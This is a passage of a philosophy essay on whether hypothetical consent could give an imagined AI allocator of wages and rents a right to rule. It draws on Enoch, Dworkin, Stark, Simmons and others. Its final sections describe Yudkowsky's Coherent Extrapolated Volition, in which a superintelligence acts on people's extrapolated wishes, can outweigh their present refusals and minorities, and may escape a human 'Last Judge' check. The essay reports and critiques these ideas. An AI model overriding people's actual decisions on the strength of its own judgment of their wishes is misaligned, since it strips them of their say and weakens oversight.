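Legal scholars had a similar dispute about economic rules. Craswell (1992), in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*, recalls an exchange between the judge Richard Posner and the philosopher Jules Coleman. Posner had defended efficient legal rules both because they were efficient and because rational people would have consented to them. Coleman answered that the second defense added nothing if the only reason to expect consent was that the rules were efficient. His argument convinced Craswell to assess the efficiency of rules directly from then on and leave consent out.

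One of his examples is a builder who uses the wrong brand of pipe, which nobody can replace without tearing down the house. The law might let the owner insist on the right pipe, or it might give her only money. Suppose the money rule saves builders more than it costs owners. A builder could then offer a lower price in return for that rule, and both sides would come out ahead, so rational parties would have agreed to it. But we infer this agreement entirely from the costs and benefits, so it cannot be a further reason for the rule.

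The same is true when a defender infers agreement from the averages. The removable allocator averages 68 and the market 50, so people who maximize expected utility would choose the allocator. Telling the landlord that he would have agreed therefore tells him only that the allocator's average is higher.

The builder's case also differs from the allocator's because an owner who loses under the money rule can ask for a lower price before she signs, so she need not end up worse off. Craswell contrasts this with rules that settle what people are entitled to before they make any deal, such as whether a factory may pollute the land around it. The neighbors can lose under such a rule without any chance to demand a better price. An allocator that sets everyone's income would be like the pollution rule, because the landlord would have no contract to turn down. The people who gain might gain enough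 to compensate him, but unless somebody actually pays him, his compensation is only hypothetical, like his consent.

### Two separate worries

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch separates two worries about hypothetical consent. The first is that it is no substitute for real consent, because consenting is a way of using a power. A woman who tells her neighbor he may borrow her car makes it permissible for him to drive it away. If she has said nothing, she has not used that power, even if she might have. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other circumstances, or to claiming a medal because you would have won.

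This worry matters only where we would normally expect consent to be necessary. Stark points out that we have a duty not to harm people whether or not we ever agreed to it. So a theory that uses hypothetical agreement to work out such moral duties, as Scanlon's does, is not using it to replace real agreement. The landlord may even have a duty to help the cleaner that does not depend on his consent. But his consent seems much more relevant to whether this particular system may decide how much he owes her and collect it.

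Enoch also worries that hypothetical consent is redundant. If people would agree to an institution, they would do so for reasons, and those reasons might support the institution without the agreement. In the poker example, the fairness of throwing in the hand provides all the justification that the imagined agreement seemed to provide. The painting example illustrates the worry about substitution, because the owner never used his power to sell.

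### The transitivity argument

Enoch turns the worry about real work into a formal argument. Applied to the allocator, it runs as follows.

1. The allocator has the right to rule in virtue of people's hypothetical consent.
2. People would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as that it would raise the lowest place from 30 to 60 and that they could dismiss it.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B holds in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
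4. So the allocator has the right to rule in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in giving it that right.

Someone could reject line 2 by saying that people would consent for no reason. Enoch finds this implausible. Theorists ask what people would accept if they were rational or well informed because such people respond better to the considerations that matter.

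Line 3 is also hard to reject, though Enoch warns that "in virtue of" can change its meaning between lines. Suppose a man would agree to the allocator because he liked its voice. His liking the voice would explain his consent but would not count in favor of the allocator, so lines 1 and 2 would be about different relations and line 4 might not follow. This ambiguity does not help a defender whose choosers are rational, because those choosers would agree for good reasons.

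Estlund accepts the reasoning as far as line 4 but denies that line 5 follows, because a ground is still a ground even if it rests on a further one. For example, a tenant owes rent because of her lease, and the lease is binding because she signed it. She therefore owes rent partly because of her signature, but this doesn't make the lease irrelevant. Line 1 is the defender's own claim, and nothing in lines 2 to 4 contradicts it, so a critic who wants to reach line 5 needs some other reason to reject line 1.

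Estlund also warns against confusing what guarantees a fact with what explains it. A gold medal in gymnastics guarantees that the winner is strong, but it isn't why she is strong. Likewise, the facts behind an imagined agreement could guarantee an institution's authority without explaining it on their own. He leaves open whether those facts are nevertheless the more fundamental explanation.

His answer defeats the argument as it stands but gives nobody a reason to believe line 1. Enoch, who also rejects the step from line 4 to line 5, offers a way to tell when hypothetical consent itself matters. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process depends on the substance being soluble, and would go the same way whichever structure made it so, then solubility explains the process better than the particular structure does. By analogy, hypothetical consent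 itself matters if it makes the same difference whatever people's reasons for consenting would have been.

Real consent generally passes this test. If the landlord signs an agreement, it binds him whether he signed out of public spirit or to get home in time for dinner. The two versions of the poker game suggest that hypothetical consent can fail it, since the player's imagined agreement doesn't bind him if he would have agreed only because he was desperate to play.

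Enoch thinks that hypothetical consent may pass in some cases. He is more doubtful about appeals to what people would accept if they were rational, because asking that may already amount to asking what reasons they have. This doubt counts against the argument for the allocator, since step 2 is about rational people. He adds that the problem might not arise if being rational just means pursuing one's own aims effectively. But the parties behind Rawls's veil do not know their own aims, so even then their choice would show little about what the landlord himself wants.

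### Will and reasons

In his 1987 essay *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, Jeremy Waldron contrasts theories that base legitimacy on what citizens actually will with theories that base it on the reasons they have. Rousseau is closest to the first view, since he thought people were unfree unless they had adopted their laws themselves. Kant is the clearest example of the second. Waldron observes that theorists move from will to reasons when they ask what people would accept instead of what they do accept.

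Unlike Waldron, Enoch turns this contrast into a dilemma. A defender might say that the landlord's hypothetical consent matters because it involves his will, but it shows only that his will would have been involved, when in fact it was not. If the defender says instead that the consent matters because of the landlord's reasons, then the consent seems to add nothing to those reasons.

Waldron thinks the answer depends on what the consent is for. Real consent can permit other people to do something, and it can also give the person who consents a duty. He denies that a hypothetical promise adds even "a scintilla" of obligation. But he thinks hypothetical consent can make an interference less wrong and sometimes permissible, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. If the same were true in politics, the allocator might be entitled to collect the landlord's rents even though the landlord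 would do nothing wrong by hiding them. Unlike the patient, however, the landlord is conscious and refuses consent.

Another problem with relying on reasons is that real people do not always act on the reasons a theorist thinks they have. Liberals usually assume that everyone can see their own way of life as one among several that a fair society should accommodate. Waldron points out that some people hold their commitments too fervently to see them this way, and concludes that liberals have many more real enemies than they tend to admit. A defender of the allocator would have to admit something similar about people whose faith forbids them to obey a machine.

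A defender can respond to Enoch's dilemma by choosing reasons, which means using the imagined agreement only to show that the allocator is justified and no longer claiming that it binds anyone. A defender who chooses the will has to find something in the landlord's own commitments that already supports the allocator. Estlund's theory of "normative consent" fits neither option neatly, because it concerns what a person ought to consent to. On that theory, if it would be wrong for the landlord to refuse, his refusal has no effect and he is under the allocator's authority as if he had agreed.

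## Using the imagined agreement to show that the allocator is justified

Rawls expected readers to ask why they should care about an agreement nobody made. His answer, which Dworkin quotes, is that we already accept the conditions of the original position, or that philosophical argument could persuade us to accept them. The imagined agreement helps us work out what those conditions imply. A defender of the AI allocator can similarly claim only that the choice behind the veil shows the allocator to be a good institution, and drop the claim that the landlord must honor what he would have signed on Monday.

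### Drawing out what people already accept

Engelmann (2010), in *The Original Position Revisited*, defends Rawls's answer with an everyday case. When a community debates where to build a road, people who want it close to their own farms don't offer that as a reason. So we already agree that some considerations don't count in public argument, and the veil of ignorance applies the same rule to principles of justice.

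Engelmann concedes that we could drop the original position and compare principles with our convictions directly. But we would then need another way to exclude the bad reasons and rank the remaining principles. The original position combines all the restrictions in a single choice. This is useful because someone can agree that wealth, talent and religion should not tilt the rules in anyone's favor, and still not know which principles would remain if all three were excluded at once.

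The result is only as secure as the conditions. Engelmann emphasizes Rawls's phrase "here and now": the conditions express what people in a liberal society currently regard as fair, and further reflection may change their minds. This is a more serious problem for a permanent allocator than for a theory, which can be revised. Suppose people installed a permanent allocator whose terms matched their convictions, and twenty years later came to believe that those who care for relatives at home deserve an income. If the allocator refused to pay it, they could not remove the allocator.

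Rawls's answer also gives the defender less than she needs, because the parties behind the veil choose principles and do not "set up a particular form of government". If she follows Rawls, she may be able to show that a just economy would do much more for the cleaner than the market does, but she would still need ordinary evidence that an AI allocator would achieve this better than a ministry with the same instructions.

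### Dworkin's deeper premise

Dworkin thinks there must be a further reason why these particular conditions appeal to us. He describes the contract as a "halfway point" in a longer argument and looks for the premise behind the contract.

Dworkin starts from the veto that a contract gives each party. A veto would be a strange way to pursue a goal such as national power or the highest average welfare, because one person could block the arrangement that served the goal best. It would be just as strange in a theory based on a duty to obey God, since people who consult their own interests are unlikely to discover what God commands. But a veto makes sense if individuals have interests they are entitled to protect. He concludes that the deeper theory behind the contract must start from a right that people have before any contract.

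Dworkin argues that the basic right behind the original position cannot be a general right to liberty, because the parties do not know whether fewer restrictions would help them overall. They might need protection from other people's freedom. The veil does secure equality, since nobody can get better terms by being rich or clever. Dworkin therefore identifies the basic right as one to equal concern and respect in the design and administration of political institutions. This right entitles the parties to take part in the original position and is not something they choose there.

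This reconstruction is awkward for anyone whose main argument is that an AI allocator would make people better off on average, because she can compare 68 with 50 without a contract. Dworkin considers a devious reason she might still want one. People may cooperate with an institution only if they think it serves each of them, and talk of an agreement could encourage that belief. He rules this out because officials must be able to state their theory of justice publicly. The same standard would rule out a company maximizing total output while using the hypothetical contract as public relations.

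It is less clear whether an allocator that leaves people no say could honor a right to equal concern and respect. Dworkin defines the right so abstractly that people who accept it can still disagree about whether it requires equal opportunity to compete for positions, equal incomes, the highest average welfare, or priority for liberty. Someone who favors average welfare could accept the permanent allocator. She could add that the veil protects against powerful people who favor their own class, and that a machine belongs to no class.

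However, the people who build the allocator do have a say. They would decide what it counts as a benefit and how it weighs a warmer flat against a shorter journey to work. The right covers the design of institutions, so it matters that the designers have a great deal of say while citizens have none.

Respect is also harder to achieve than concern. Dworkin says that people have a right to equal concern and respect because they can make plans and "give justice", which roughly means to deal fairly with others. A permanent allocator could house and feed people without ever calling on their judgment about what is fair. It could therefore plausibly show them equal concern, as a farmer can for every cow in a herd, but it would be hard for it to show them respect. The removable allocator has a better chance of showing both, especially if citizens can also change its goals.

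Dworkin also requires officials to fit their decisions into a coherent public program. Suppose an official feels it is unjust to punish attempted murder as severely as murder, but also believes that guilt depends only on what a person intended. If he cannot find a principle that reconciles these views, he has to give one up. An astronomer with a puzzling observation could keep it and wait for a better theory, but an official who relied on unexplained intuitions might be hiding prejudice, even from himself. An AI allocator might discover that people do better when families in the east of a city get larger flats, without anyone being able to say why. By Dworkin's standard, it should not act on this pattern until someone can state a principle that supports it.

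Engelmann denies that Rawls needs a deeper theory, because he thinks explanation ends with the convictions we share, including the conviction that people are moral equals. This disagreement makes little difference to the case for the allocator. The defender has to argue from equality whether it is a natural right or a shared conviction, and the landlord may accept equality and still deny that it justifies an allocator.

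### The gardener's bill

Stark accepts that hypothetical consent does not bind anyone, but defends hypothetical contract theories anyway. She imagines someone weeding her garden without asking and then demanding $25, arguing that she would have agreed to that price. Even if this is true, he has no right to the money. If she had actually hired him for $25, he could have made her pay.

Officials who collect the landlord's rents because of what he would have signed on Monday are in the same position as the gardener. The gardener cannot charge for his work, but it may still have improved the garden. In Stark's view, a hypothetical agreement can show that political principles are justified without showing that people must obey them or that a state may enforce them, and this is no criticism of the agreement.

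Stark argues that moral contract theories escape the objection partly because they do not try to justify force, so she warns against borrowing Scanlon's moral theory for politics. Thomas Nagel, for example, suggests replacing "unforced general agreement" in Scanlon's formula with "enforced conformity", and Stark objects that this difference is crucial. If she is right, showing that nobody could reasonably reject a removable allocator would give people a reason to cooperate with it, but would not entitle anyone to force them to.

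For political theories, Stark proposes that principles must be justified before people can have a duty to comply with them, and that people must have this duty before the state may coerce them. Each step needs its own argument. She calls justified principles "legitimate", but does not mean that anyone has the right to enforce them. An American can think that Canada has an excellent government without normally being required to obey its laws.

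### A fair procedure or a signpost

Critics who find hypothetical agreement redundant doubt that it can justify even a principle, because they think it only points to principles that are good for other reasons. Stark thinks this reverses Rawls's view. Like Lyons, she reads him as holding that what makes a principle just is that people would choose it under fair conditions, so the agreement is essential to the justification.

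She explains why this might be plausible. People have equal moral standing, so nobody should have authority over others who have no reason to recognize it. People also disagree deeply about morality, so the principles that govern them should not depend on one group's moral outlook. A theorist can meet both requirements by asking what people would choose if they were rational, understood human needs and lacked irrelevant information. Actual people would then have reason to adopt the same principles.

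The landlord will dispute that last step. He has reason to adopt the result only if he has reason to disregard what the veil hides from him. Stark does not try to settle this, because she is defending the general approach and not any particular version of it. She claims that such arguments are not empty, and she seems to be right, but they can still fail to persuade someone who rejects their starting point.

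Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, sees a related problem in Rawls's idea of a reasonable person, who is willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to abide by them if others will. Simmons argues that because Rawls has political cooperation in mind, people who would rather live alone or in small voluntary groups count as unreasonable from the start. A farming commune that wanted nothing from the allocator and offered it nothing could be counted as unreasonable in the same way. The defender could then say that all reasonable people would accept the allocator, but only because her definition of "reasonable" had excluded the commune.

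Even a fair procedure yields only abstract principles. Stark notes that many incompatible sets of laws could satisfy a principle that permits private property. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, consider this a serious limitation for automated decisions. A program that predicts reoffending must balance the harm of detaining people who would not have reoffended against the harm of releasing people who will. An allocator of disability payments would have to balance refusing people who cannot work against paying people who can. Reasonable people could agree on every constitutional principle and still disagree about how to strike these balances, so the imagined agreement would leave many of the allocator's decisions without a justification.

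Rawls and Nagel both suggest that a society governed by principles everyone has reason to accept comes close to being voluntary. Stark finds this somewhat misleading. She imagines a merchant who sells goods from a manufacturer with dangerous working conditions. The merchant might do so because a gang threatens her, because she would otherwise go out of business, or because she believes in free markets and sees nothing wrong with it. She accepts what she is doing for its own sake only in the last case. A cleaner who welcomed the allocator's principles would resemble the merchant who believes in free markets.

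The landlord would be more like a patient who refuses surgery despite having good reason to have it. Stark points out that if surgeons operate anyway, the patient has not had the operation voluntarily, however good the reasons for it were.

### Good businesses and unwilling customers

Simmons explains why a justified state may still lack the right to rule a particular person. To justify a kind of state, its defenders must show people who object to all states that this kind is morally acceptable and preferable to any realistic alternative without a state. Legitimacy, the right to rule, depends instead on the state's relations with each person, so a state can have that right over some of its residents and not others.

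Simmons compares states with businesses. An insurance company, however efficient and charitable, cannot bill you unless you have had some dealings with it, such as buying a policy. He thinks we should evaluate both an institution's general merits and its history with each person, because the two evaluations can conflict, as they do in a benevolent dictatorship.

Suppose the defender shows that the removable allocator is fair, very probably raises the lowest place from 30 to 60, and is better than the market and every other realistic option. Legislators would then have a strong reason to adopt it. On Simmons's preferred view, the landlord would have a moral reason not to undermine it, and probably a reason to support it. But the company that built the allocator would not be entitled to switch it on and start collecting his rents.

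An allocator without a right to rule could still be justified in particular actions. Simmons thinks that even the Nazi government was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone may restrain a rapist. Similarly, an unauthorized allocator that controlled a city's delivery vans during a flood might be justified in sending insulin to a hospital that had run out. That would not justify it in setting the drivers' wages a week later.

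However, Simmons's standard is so demanding that critics can make little use of it against AI in particular. He believes that a state's legitimacy depends on its subjects' voluntary choices, and that no existing state is legitimate toward even a majority of its subjects. Under this standard, an elected government that taxed the landlord in the market would probably have no right to do so either. But he also thinks that states become more legitimate as they become more voluntary, so the standard still allows comparisons.

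Fives argues in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* that legitimate authority has several grounds, including distributive justice. If so, the allocator's fairness would count toward a right to rule. The defender would still have to explain how much weight fairness carries when people have not consented and the allocator has displaced a government they elected.

### Whether a duty of justice closes the gap

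Rawls relies on more than hypothetical agreement to explain why people should comply with just institutions. Stark points out that, for Rawls, obligations arise from voluntary acts, and citizens generally have no political obligation in this strict sense. They do have a natural duty, which holds whether or not they have agreed to it. It requires them to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help establish just institutions where there are none.

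The defender could use this duty to complete her argument. The choice behind the veil would show that the allocator is just, and the natural duty would require people to comply with the allocator.

Rawls says that the parties in the original position would choose the natural duty of justice, so he may seem to be supporting one imagined agreement with another. Engelmann replies that their choice is not what makes the duty binding. Someone who killed your dog could not excuse himself by saying he had never promised not to be cruel. Similarly, if two people spend a day picking mushrooms together and one takes 90% of the harvest, he cannot defend this by saying he never agreed to be just.

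These examples show that people can owe each other fairness without having promised it. But suppose a stranger with a good scale and excellent judgment would divide the mushroom pickers' harvest more fairly than either of them would. He may tell them so, but their duty to be fair to each other does not entitle him to take the basket and divide it himself. Likewise, the allocator's builders are not entitled to impose its decisions on people just because those people owe each other fairness.

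Another problem for the defender is that the duty to comply covers only institutions that "exist and apply to us", and the allocator doesn't exist until someone installs it. The existing arrangement is a market with redistribution by an elected government. If that arrangement is reasonably just, people have a duty to support it, and a company that overrode the government to install an allocator would violate that duty. If it is unjust, people should help to establish something better, but this could be a reformed market or a more generous welfare state.

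Once the allocator exists, the landlord can still ask why it applies to him. If controlling his bank account were enough to make it apply, its builders could gain a right to rule by seizing power and then governing fairly. Simmons makes a similar complaint about Rawls's duty to support and comply with just institutions. He accepts that people may have a duty to support such institutions, but thinks that claiming a particular duty to comply with one's own assumes what needs to be proved.

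He also argues that general duties cannot single out one institution. A duty to promote justice would give someone reason to support every just state, and could even give them more reason to support a needier state abroad than their own. If two companies ran equally fair allocators in the same country and both billed the landlord, his duty to promote justice would not determine which one he should pay.

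Followers of Kant might reply that everyone has a right to security and welfare, that a state is needed to provide these efficiently, and that each person must therefore join one. Simmons answers that a state can function even if some residents aren't members, and that people might do their fair share for others privately. He treats it as an empirical question whether joining a state is the best way for a particular person to fulfill her duties.

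In the allocator's case, the answer would depend on who stayed out. A few hermits would make no difference to the cleaner. But if most landlords refused to take part, the allocator might not have enough housing to distribute, and the cleaner might never reach 60. It would then be hard to deny that the landlords had a duty to contribute. However, the duty would be to contribute to some effective scheme, and an elected government could run one.

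The natural duty is most useful to the defender if a society has already adopted the allocator by acceptable means. It could then help explain why a landlord who had opposed the allocator should comply. The defender would need a separate argument about which means are acceptable.

### Dworkin's hypothetical insurance

Dworkin criticizes hypothetical contracts, but he relies on hypothetical choices in his own theory of justice. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, describes the problem Dworkin wanted to solve. Dworkin thinks citizens should have equal resources. A society can divide land and goods equally, but not health or talent, so it has to decide how much to compensate people who are disabled, ill or short of marketable skills.

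Dworkin's solution is to ask how much insurance people would buy against such misfortunes if they had equal wealth and faced equal risks. The state can then collect taxes in place of premiums and pay compensation in place of insurance payouts. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of a disabling illness, and that the typical person would pay $200 a year for a policy that paid $20,000. A $200 tax on each person would raise $200,000, enough to pay $20,000 to each of the ten people expected to become ill.

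Dworkin's imagined insurance market can be read as consistent with his objection to hypothetical contracts. A healthy taxpayer might protest that he never bought a policy. If Dworkin replied only that the taxpayer would have bought one, he would be making the mistake for which he criticized Rawls. But he can reply that the taxpayer already owes something, because good health gives him more than an equal share of resources, and that the imagined market determines only how much he owes.

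The scheme still depends on the claim that people are entitled to equal shares, which the taxpayer may reject. He might also never have bought insurance. He would then have to pay the same $200, and nobody could tell him that he would have agreed to it.

An AI system could use hypothetical choices in the same limited way. The students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments mostly wanted an income floor but disagreed about how high it should be. An elected government that had decided to guarantee a floor could ask an AI system to estimate how much protection people would buy if they all faced the same risk of poverty. The estimate would help the government set the floor, but the government would need another source of authority to tax people for it.

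### Confusing good decisions with the right to make them

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. They base this on a critical reading of selected work, which does not show how common the mistake is.

They separate these issues using the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who exercises power, how, and for what purpose. Accuracy and efficiency concern how a system makes decisions, so they don't directly bear on who is entitled to make them. For example, a careful investor might manage an impulsive friend's money better than she does, but he has no right to take it over.

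This confusion can help the systems that critics want to restrain. If a critic calls a welfare algorithm illegitimate because it makes too many errors, its developer can fix the errors and claim that it is now legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that some writers avoid this by treating accuracy and fairness as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy.

Public acceptance is also unreliable evidence of a right to rule. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of their daily lives. If an allocator had paid everyone's rent for ten years, people might approve of it mainly because they could not imagine managing without it.

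A government might say that it already has authority and is only using a better tool. Stone and Mittelstadt partly agree. For example, a company with a legitimate power to hire does not necessarily need new authority to screen applicants with software. But when automation gives power to new people or changes what existing officials can do, the new arrangement needs its own authorization. They cite COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, which gave the company behind it influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. Likewise, a ministry with the right to set welfare benefits could use an AI system to calculate them, but that right would not extend to an allocator that also set wages and rents.

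## Appealing to what each person would accept by their own commitments

Dworkin concedes a case in which imagined consent does seem to matter. An unconscious woman arrives at a hospital and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent, which she cannot give, but most people think they may go ahead because she would have agreed if she had been awake. A defender of the AI allocator could try to build on this case by dropping the veil of ignorance and appealing to what each citizen would accept given their own commitments.

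### Why the unconscious patient's consent counts

The patient's case is convincing partly because her own attitudes favor the transfusion, since she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about. It is also convincing because nobody can ask her, so the doctors are not substituting a guess for an answer she could give.

In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund describes a harder choice that shows why the patient's own attitudes matter. Surgeons can remove the fingers of a saxophonist's left hand, ending his career, or they can save his career but let a disease spread that will leave him unable to sing. If he cannot tell them what he wants, Estlund thinks they should consider what he has come close to choosing, which may differ from what is best for him. The choice is hypothetical, but the beliefs and desires they consult are his own, and he would have relied on them if he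 had been able to think the matter over. Estlund admits that he has only sketched this idea, but it explains why a stranger's preference for singing would be irrelevant.

### Two patients who would both refuse

Enoch tests the idea on two more unconscious patients. One is a woman whose religion, Christian Science, forbids transfusions, as Enoch describes it. The other is a man terrified of needles. Both would refuse the transfusion if they were awake, and they have equally good reasons to go on living. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the man. He is unsure whether they may treat the woman, but he is confident that treating her is at least more troubling.

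The obvious explanations don't work. The doctors can't separate the two patients by asking what they would say if awake, because both would say no. Asking what they would say if fully rational doesn't help either, because we can suppose that rationality would cure him of his fear and her of her faith. They may also feel the same afterwards. Her religion might forbid her to accept blood without holding that it is bad to have received it, so she could be as glad to be alive as he is.

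Enoch thinks their objections differ in how deep they go. The man may see his fear as something that happens to him and wish he could get rid of it. The woman identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does. Giving her a transfusion would attack who she is, while giving him one would not.

This also gives Enoch a reply to the transitivity argument, according to which the reasons behind an imagined consent provide all the justification. A Jehovah's Witness would have the same claim as the Christian Scientist, though her doctrine is different. The doctor may think both doctrines are false, but he has to respect that the commitment is the patient's own.

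A critic could answer that only the commitment matters, not the imagined consent. Enoch doesn't much mind which description is right, but he gives a case in which the two differ. A devoted Christian Scientist would have lost his nerve and asked for the blood transfusion if he had been awake. Enoch suspects that this patient differs both from a steadfast believer and from someone without the faith. If so, both the patient's commitment and the choice he would have made matter. The evidence for this is a set of intuitions about invented patients, and Enoch accepts that someone may find a better explanation of them.

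Citizens who would refuse an AI allocator can differ in the same way. One man may be embarrassed by his fear of computers and trying to overcome it. A woman may belong to a church that forbids its members to take orders from a machine. On Enoch's account, imposing the allocator on her would be worse than imposing it on him. But both of them are conscious, which raises a different problem.

### Having the final say

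Enoch imagines that he asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter, who worries about his health, won't pass it. He explains that he knows the risks and that it is his body. If she still refuses, she wrongs him, even though salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments.

He concludes that we care about consent for two reasons. One is nonalienation, which means other people treat you in line with your deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means you have the final say over certain matters. The woman in the coma cannot exercise her sovereignty, but the doctors can still treat her in line with her deep commitments.

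Whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why we wanted consent. A patient's hypothetical consent may be enough if we wanted to avoid acting against her commitments, but not if we wanted her consent because the decision was hers, since she has not decided anything. Enoch considers a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. An editor who corrects it might be respecting her authority over the piece. But if she insists that the note is right, he can't claim to respect her authority by changing it, even if the new note fits her style better.

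Enoch also mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent you taking it from his office without asking. Similarly, someone could be willing to vote for an allocator but furious if a company switched it on without a vote.

In politics, Enoch thinks both concerns matter, but he is especially sure about sovereignty, because political disputes are partly about who gets to decide. He finds it "entirely ludicrous" to force a policy on someone who objects and tell him that his liberty is intact because his deeper commitments support the policy. Suiting everyone's deep commitments counts in an arrangement's favor, but a dictatorship that did so would still be a dictatorship. Enoch therefore calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless." He suggests that Dworkin's attack on hypothetical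 contracts may be so plausible because contracts, too, are mainly about who has the final say.

A defender of the allocator can fairly reply that no individual citizen has the final say in politics. An elected government taxes the landlord however he votes. If sovereignty gave each citizen a veto, no government could respect it, and the allocator would be no worse than the rest. Enoch does not work out how much say each citizen is owed, but his argument shows that imagined consent cannot replace that say, whatever the amount. This defeats an appeal to imagined consent for a permanent allocator that leaves people no say. It also defeats the appeal for a removable allocator that someone installs without asking people, even though they would have a say afterwards.

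### What the veil takes away

The patient's consent and the consent of Rawls's parties are both hypothetical, but Estlund shows that we arrive at them differently. For attitude-based consent, we start from a particular person's actual beliefs and desires and work out what she would have chosen. For standard-based consent, we start from attitudes that a theorist has stipulated and work out what anyone with those attitudes would choose if they met a standard of rationality or morality. Hobbes's contract relies on a standard of rationality, and Rawls's also relies on a moral one, because the veil makes the parties impartial.

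Like Stark, Estlund is unconvinced by Rawls's suggestion that a society built on his principles comes close to being voluntary. To put a real man, Joe, into the original position, we would have to give him a "thorough make-over." We would remove most of what he cares about and replace it with a desire for primary goods, in proportions that Rawls has chosen and that probably match nobody's real priorities. Joe would then choose what everyone else chooses, and we would learn nothing about what he wants. This is a serious flaw in any attempt to present the choice behind the veil as Joe's own, though Estlund does not consider it a flaw in Rawls's theory of justice, which aims to identify just principles.

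If the doctors asked whether the Christian Scientist would accept blood without knowing her religion, and then reported that she had agreed, nobody would think they had respected her. A defender treats the woman whose church forbids obedience to machines the same way by saying that she would have chosen the allocator behind the veil. The patient's imagined consent has force because it rests on her own attitudes, and the veil removes such attitudes.

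The defender could restore those attitudes, but she would lose the unanimous agreement that the veil provided. The landlord, who expects to lose from the change, would probably refuse. The woman from the church would refuse even if she expected to gain.

Unlike the patient, both of them can be reached by letter. A defender might rightly answer that asking millions of people about every daily decision would take too long. If a road floods, an allocator cannot telephone every household before sending the milk by another route. It could sensibly guess their preferences from their past orders, and they could complain if the guess was wrong. But whether to install the allocator at all is a single question that a government could put on a ballot. Nobody can ask infants or people not yet born, so someone has to judge what would be good for them, but that is no reason not to ask the adults.

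Enoch notes that we may not want the state to judge which of its citizens' commitments are deep. If an allocator's authority depended on that judgment, its operators would have an incentive to treat every objection as something like a fear of needles rather than as a deep commitment.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some proposals for advanced AI start from people's real attitudes and try to work out where they lead. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one of its examples, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honor his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

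Fred lacks only one fact, but Yudkowsky wants a superintelligent AI to correct for more than missing facts. It would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished ..." and had developed further together. It would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. This process idealizes people's character as well as their knowledge. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, then his extrapolated wishes do not include the murder.

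Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard its conclusions would be to explain to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once. He might need years of education to accept other conclusions, and some would remain incomprehensible to him.

The proposal preserves what people care about much better than a veil does. It also gives a serious answer to the question of whose idea of benevolence an AI should follow. Yudkowsky asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to extrapolate the wishes of the whole human race rather than program in their own doctrines, so he thinks he should do the same.

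An allocator is only one possible result of such a process. Yudkowsky presents it as a way to find out what system people would want, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or nothing at all. He also thinks it should settle a few background rules that people can understand and leave the details of their lives alone, so an AI that set every wage and rent would go far beyond what he has in mind.

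Agreement between extrapolated wishes depends on how strong and settled the wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. In his example, a strong and settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. The process could therefore block an allocator that most people mildly favored and a small minority firmly opposed, even if it would have won a referendum. He also says that the process should be slow to act on a "yes" and listen carefully for a "no." If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecake, but a poor reason to make them eat it. Later in the essay, he reclassifies these rules as features that people might eventually want but that the starting process might not include, so they may not protect a minority.

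If people's wishes were too contradictory or unpredictable to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the system to shut down safely or call a programmer instead of guessing. Those problems would be easy to spot, but it would be much harder to notice if the system confidently extrapolated to the wrong answer. He considers appointing a "Last Judge," who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop it. But moral progress can look horrifying in advance. Most Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that the system has made a mistake, and a judge who can't understand the outcome has no other way to check it. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the idea only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with complicated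 goals.

Yudkowsky takes refusal very seriously when one person claims to know what another really wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it," and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, since an AI that granted a fatal wish after Fred had ignored its warnings would be little better than a murderer. Under his proposal, people's present decisions carry some weight, but their future selves' predictable regret can outweigh them. He also accepts that the process may permanently overrule a minority. If he were in an overruled 5% whose philosophy called for complete individual freedom, he would still consider that better than being dead.

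So the landlord's refusal would be one piece of evidence about his volition, and the system would decide how much weight to give it. In Enoch's terms, the proposal could do well on nonalienation for people whose wishes agree, less well for the outvoted 5%, and badly on sovereignty for everyone. Yudkowsky would dispute the last point. He counts it as an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to an outside god, and he expects people's direct votes to take over as they become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, the system would judge how wise they were. He said that he might abandon the whole idea within a year.

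### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

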